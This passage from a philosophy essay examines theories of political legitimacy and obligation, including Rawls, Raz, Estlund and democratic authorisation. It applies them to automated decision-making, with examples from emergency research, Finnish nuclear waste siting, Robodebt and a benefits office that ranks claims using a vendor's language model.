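Fair play also leaves open how much people owe. Sandel might have owed the repairman Sam something without owing fifty dollars, and a citizen might owe her neighbours a fair contribution without owing exactly what the tax office demands.

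### A duty to support just institutions

Rawls's natural duty of justice avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on receiving benefits. Rawls thought people behind the veil of ignorance would choose it as the most direct way to keep just institutions stable.

Law can turn such a general duty into a specific one. The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave the example of typhus, which lice spread. If most people stay infested, one person who removes the lice from her clothes achieves little. Once a law gets nearly everyone to do it, her refusal could let the disease return, so the law gives her a stronger reason to act. Hare was a utilitarian, but someone who starts from justice can make the same point.

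The main objection is still Simmons's, that a duty to support every just state does not tie anyone to a particular one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a citizen's taxes would do more for justice in a poor country than at home, she could best fulfil the duty by evading tax and donating the money. Waldron replied in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) that some institutions are just or unjust in how they treat a limited set of people. A body that divides the water in one valley has to be fair to the farmers there, so its rules apply to those farmers in a way that they do not apply to foreigners who admire it.

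This explains why a claimant should not obey another country's benefits office, but it does less to explain why she must obey her own. If two equally just bodies each claimed the right to allocate support in her town, something besides their justice would have to determine which one she should obey.

### Authority as a service

For Raz, an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. His "normal justification thesis" holds that a person normally has authority over someone who would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by following that person's directives than by acting on her own judgment. The directives should rest on those same reasons, so she would count the reasons twice if she weighed a directive alongside them. She should instead let the directive replace her own weighing.

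Suppose the claimant wants to know whether she should return her interim payments. She has a reason not to keep money that others need more, but the office knows who else is waiting and she does not. If she would reach the right answer in 60 out of 100 such cases by herself, and in 90 by following the office's instructions, Raz's thesis supports the office's authority over her on this matter. A retired caseworker with access to the same files might be right in 95 cases without the office's instructions, and so have no reason to defer to it.

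Raz accepted this uneven result. He thought an expert on medicines might not be subject to the government's authority over drug safety, although most of her neighbours were. On his view, no real state has as much authority as it claims.

A more serious worry is that good judgment does not seem to entitle anyone to give orders. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of a careful investor whose friend wastes money. The investor would manage the friend's finances better than the friend does, but may not take them over. Raz has an answer, because he later added that an authority is justified only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. People can reasonably want to run their own finances even if they run them badly.

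That condition does not help much with public decisions, which nobody can make alone. A committee of experts that seized power and ruled well could meet the condition as easily as an elected parliament. Scott Hershovitz, an American legal philosopher, objects that Raz treats the people who make the rules and the people who must follow them as separate groups, although in a democracy they are largely the same.

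### An equal say

Some philosophers think the main problem with political power is inequality rather than lost freedom. Any shared rule limits what people can do, but it is worse if some people make the rules for others who have no comparable say. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that democracy can solve this problem by giving everyone equal influence. Citizens who elect representatives can still have roughly equal influence if they can find out what candidates intend to do, challenge representatives' decisions and vote them out.

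A democracy can set rules for automated systems without its voters understanding software. Parliaments decide how much capital an insurance company must hold and what discrimination it must avoid, but they let the company set each customer's premium. They could likewise limit what an automated system may do and let engineers work out how to comply. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that rich people have more influence than poor people in every existing democracy, but they argue that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a flawed democratic decision can still have some.

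An equal vote, however, is not enough to make a rule legitimate. If ten neighbours vote nine to one to sell the dissenter's car, she has had as much influence as anyone else, but the others still have no right to sell it. A defender of democracy therefore needs to explain which matters people may put to a vote and who should have a vote. The voters cannot settle the second question by voting, because someone must first decide who they are.

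### Refusals that do not count

The American philosopher David Estlund proposes a theory of "normative consent" that does not require anyone to actually consent. The theory is meant to help explain a state's power to create duties. As Enoch notes in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund separates this power from the state's permission to enforce its commands.

In Estlund's example, an aeroplane has crashed and a flight attendant is trying to help the injured. She tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, but he refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that Joe has a duty to consent, so his refusal has no effect, and he is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Most people think consent is void if it is wrong to give it, as when someone agrees to be a slave. Estlund concludes, by symmetry, that a refusal is void if it is wrong to refuse.

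Gopal Sreenivasan objected in 2009 that the duty to consent may not be needed to explain why Joe must follow the attendant's instructions. People will die without Joe's help, which is why he must not refuse, and that seems to be enough to explain why he must follow the instructions. This objection resembles the Transitivity Argument against hypothetical consent.

Estlund could answer that a duty to help is not yet a duty to obey. Joe could help by fetching bandages when the attendant wants him to carry stretchers, and authority would let her decide which he does. That is fair, but the need for one person to coordinate the rescue may explain her authority just as well. The symmetry is also doubtful, because someone who wrongly fails to promise a friend a lift has still not made a promise.

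A state needs much more than the attendant does, who has some training and gives orders for perhaps an hour. Edmundson (2011) describes Estlund's theory as a response to the "problem of massive nonconsent", that hardly anyone has agreed to be governed. Edmundson argues that such theories keep too few of the virtues of everyday consent to justify political obligation. One of those virtues is surely that people can refuse, and Estlund's theory takes away that ability when they try to use it.

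### Research on patients who cannot answer

Regulators have faced the same problem in emergency medicine. Some injuries kill so quickly that researchers cannot test new treatments if they have to wait for consent. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration therefore allowed some emergency research without consent (21 CFR 50.24). The exception applies only if patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment might benefit the patients themselves. The patients must also be unable to consent, and there must be no time to find someone who can consent for them.

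The regulation also requires an ethics board to approve the study and an independent committee to monitor the data. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where they will work and publish the plans and risks in advance. They must try to reach a relative who could object. As soon as possible, they must tell the patient or her representative about the study and explain that she can leave it.

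The trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, showed why it matters to apply these conditions strictly. Between 2003 and 2006, ambulance crews gave badly bleeding patients either PolyHeme or saline. Ambulances did not usually carry blood, so it was reasonable to suppose that patients would want to take the chance. But patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it for up to twelve hours after their injury, even in hospital, where blood was available. The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued in 2006 that this part of the trial did not meet the regulation, because blood was a satisfactory treatment.

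Ernest Moore and colleagues reported in 2009 that 13.4 per cent of the patients assigned to PolyHeme had died within 30 days, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others. The trial had 714 patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference does not show that the trial was wrong, since researchers run trials to find out results they do not know. The objection to the trial was that patients in hospital faced a risk they had little reason to accept.

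People who had heard about the trial could opt out by wearing a special bracelet, but a visitor from another city would probably not have known to ask for one. For most patients, a judgment about their interests, made by researchers and checked by others, replaced consent until they woke up. The community consultations were only advisory.

### A town's veto over nuclear waste

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government cannot approve a nuclear waste repository unless the municipality that would host it agrees. Parliament must then confirm the government's decision, and the national radiation safety authority has to give its own assessment. Posiva, which Finland's nuclear power producers own, studied four municipalities in detail and chose Eurajoki. Its council voted in favour by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and parliament confirmed the government's decision in 2001 by 159 to 3.

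The council's agreement meant more than the advice of a citizen jury, because the council could have stopped the project by refusing. The town also had a reasonable fallback, since it would have kept its two existing nuclear reactors and their tax revenue if it had turned down the repository. A poor town with no other prospects might have found it much harder to refuse.

But the council's consent was collective. Residents who opposed the repository had to accept it, and neighbouring municipalities had no veto. The people who will live there over the many thousands of years that the waste stays dangerous had no veto either, and they have to rely on the engineering and the safety authority's judgment.

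A veto of this kind works best for things that stay in one place. A town could veto a data centre, but a ranking rule that offices apply across a whole country isn't located in any one town.

### Genetic changes that descendants inherit

Future people are the clearest case of the problem, because nobody can ask them for consent. Some bioethicists have opposed changes to the human germ line because the descendants who would inherit them have not consented. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that this objection is confused.

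People who do not exist yet can neither give nor withhold consent. They may approve later, but approval after the event is not consent, because consent protects people by requiring others to get it before they act. If someone steals your bicycle and you later decide that you do not mind, you have forgiven a theft rather than agreed to a loan.

Gunderson thinks the substitutes for consent fail too. Doctors can estimate what an unconscious patient would want from her past choices or from what people around her usually want, but nobody, including a proxy, knows what people will value several generations from now. Some writers would presume consent to improvements that almost anyone would want, such as a better memory, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas points out that memory can be a curse for someone who needs to forget things.

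The objection is also too broad. It would forbid parents to prevent Tay-Sachs disease, which kills most affected children when they are very young, because the child had not consented. Parents who emigrate also change their descendants' lives without their consent, and few people object to that.

Gunderson would replace consent with respect for moral autonomy, the ability to reason about right and wrong and act accordingly. This standard favours a change that helped people control violent urges and counts against one that dulled their empathy. It gives regulators a reason to act without guessing what anyone will want, but it leaves them a great deal to decide, because a change that reduced both aggression and courage could make moral action easier in some situations and harder in others. It also gives little guidance on diseases that cause pain without affecting anyone's moral abilities.

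### Theories of the state and automated decisions

Stone and Mittelstadt ask whether theories designed for states can legitimise automated decisions about people. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate the question of who may hold power from how that person uses it and for what purpose. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how a decision-maker uses power. They think researchers who discuss only these three may end up endorsing power that nobody had a right to hold.

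They are mainly concerned with automation that shifts power to someone new. For example, American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. This gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state. By contrast, an insurer may need no further authorisation to automate decisions it is already entitled to make, provided automation does not change its power.

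Like Chung and Schiff, they find consent inadequate where people cannot avoid a system. They add that poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so if only consent could make a system legitimate, the poor would be the most exposed to illegitimate systems.

In his later work *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls held that political power is legitimate, even without individual consent, when those who hold it follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Stone and Mittelstadt think this is too abstract to settle how an automated system should work. Suppose one setting of a program that decides whom to detain would detain 100 people who would not have reoffended and release 50 who would, while another would detain 60 of the first kind and release 90 of the second. Reasonable citizens could endorse the same constitution and still disagree about which setting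 to use.

They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. So their conclusion that theories of the state fit automated decisions poorly seems too strong when public bodies make those decisions. A legislature can authorise a benefits office to rank claims much as it authorises a tax office to audit returns. The theories fit much less well when a private company makes the important choices and no public body reviews them.

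### Public recognition as an aim

Abiri wants regulators to make public acceptance an aim in its own right, alongside safety. He proposes that institutions people already trust should make the rules for AI, explain them in familiar terms and let people challenge decisions. For example, a legislature or agency could adopt the written principles that guide a model, publish its reasons and revise the principles through a public procedure. He calls this "public constitutional AI".

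The aim is less convincing than the proposals. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), which found that mere legal form made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even when the policy was online censorship and the law didn't guarantee them any rights. A regulator that seeks recognition could therefore gain some by putting an unjust rule into legal form. Abiri warns against such theatre, partly because people may see through it, but it would be objectionable even if nobody did.

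His proposals have a better justification. If an elected legislature adopts a model's principles, citizens gain a share in making them, as defenders of democratic authorisation want. A clear explanation also helps a claimant find mistakes, whether or not it makes her feel better about the office.

### Contestability

A rule is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it and get it changed. This requires four things, all of which the benefits office could provide.

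The claimant would need **notice** that a machine had ranked her. She would need **reasons**, such as that she was 412th, the money ran out after the 400th claim, and she had lost ten points for missing an appointment. She would also need an **appeal** to someone independent who could see the full record and had to answer by a certain date. If she had missed the appointment because she was in hospital, the reviewer could restore her points. Finally, someone would need the **power to change the rule**. If a third of successful appeals involved hospital stays, it would make little sense to keep deducting the points until each patient appealed.

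Contestability differs from consent in its timing and in who has the last word. A person can stop something from happening to her by withholding consent, but by the time she appeals she is already subject to the decision, and she may lose. Not appealing doesn't show agreement either, since she may be too ill to write or may expect to fail. Gunderson's argument about later approval suggests that even a claimant who came to like the ranking would not have consented to it.

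Letting people contest rules cannot give anyone a right to rule. A kidnapper who sets up an impartial complaints office still has no right to hold his victim. Contestability is more useful for supporting the other grounds of legitimacy. Appeals can correct unjust rules, make an authority's directions more accurate, and give citizens some influence between elections.

A right to appeal means little if successful appeals don't change how the government applies the rule. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated calculations to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of people on benefits, often by assuming that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. From 2017, tribunal members repeatedly found that this assumption could not establish a debt. A royal commission explained in 2023 that the government neither challenged these rulings in the tribunal's higher division, which published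 its decisions, nor stopped using the method. People who appealed could win, but the government kept billing others until late 2019.

A company's own appeals process can also be hollow when the reviewers depend on the company. Meta created the Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about users' posts. The board publishes its reasons and has made those decisions more transparent, but it relies on Meta for information and for action on its advice. Abiri adds that such a board can improve how Meta uses its power without showing why Meta should have it.

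Individual appeals also miss problems that no one person can see. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, therefore argue that groups must be able to challenge AI companies too. Groups need the means to organise, independent bodies to hear them, and information from sources besides the company. A claimant cannot tell from her own letter that disabled people lose twice as many points for missed appointments, but an association with access to the office's records could. Cohen and Suzor also accept some protest outside official channels, and mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

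### The office, its vendor and a developer abroad

Suppose the vendor built its ranking on a language model from a company in another country, and training has led the model to give fluent doctors' letters more weight than clumsy ones. The claimant loses points because her doctor writes badly. Three organisations have affected the decision, and the grounds lead to different conclusions about them.

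| Ground | Public office | Vendor | Developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair play | May ask her to do her share in a fair scheme that benefits her | Can claim its fee from the office, but nothing from her | Has no claim on her |
| Natural duty of justice | Has authority if the benefits system is just and applies to her | Has none of its own; can only assist the office | Is not an institution she has to support |
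| Service conception | Has authority where she does better by following it | May deserve officials' deference if its ranking is accurate | Deserves deference only if its model is reliable at this task |
| Democratic authorisation | Has authority if the law permits the ranking and officials answer for it | May make technical choices within public limits | Answers to no one she can vote for, though her legislature can restrict its product |
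| Normative consent | Has authority if she would be wrong to refuse it | Has none unless she has a duty to accept this particular firm | Has none unless she has a duty to accept a foreign firm |

The sharpest conflict is between the service conception and democratic authorisation. If the ranking identifies need better than any caseworker but no law permits it, Raz's thesis gives officials a reason to follow it, while a democrat would object that nobody authorised it. If parliament knowingly authorises a crude ranking, the democrat would accept it as legitimate, but Raz's thesis would give officials no reason to follow it.

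The democrat has the better case, because a ranking can be accurate only by some standard. Before anyone can say that it finds the neediest people, someone has to decide whether constant pain counts for more than having three children to feed. Experts can inform that choice, but they have no special right to make it for everyone else. Once a public body has made that choice, Raz's reasons for deferring to a more accurate tool become much stronger.

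Even if the office had authority to rank new claims, that would not by itself entitle it to take back money it had already paid. Fair play gives the claimant some reason to return an overpayment, since other people are waiting for support, but much less reason to return money that she was entitled to when she received it and has since spent on food.

Stone and Mittelstadt would say that the developer's choices need legitimation if they substantially affect her interests. The developer might object that it needs no authority over her, because it only sells a model and gives her no orders. A calculator company could say the same, but this model, unlike a calculator, favors well-written letters. She has little chance of making a foreign company retrain its model. Her own government can require the office to test the model on letters from many doctors before buying it, and can forbid the office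 to use it if the test shows that good prose adds ten points.
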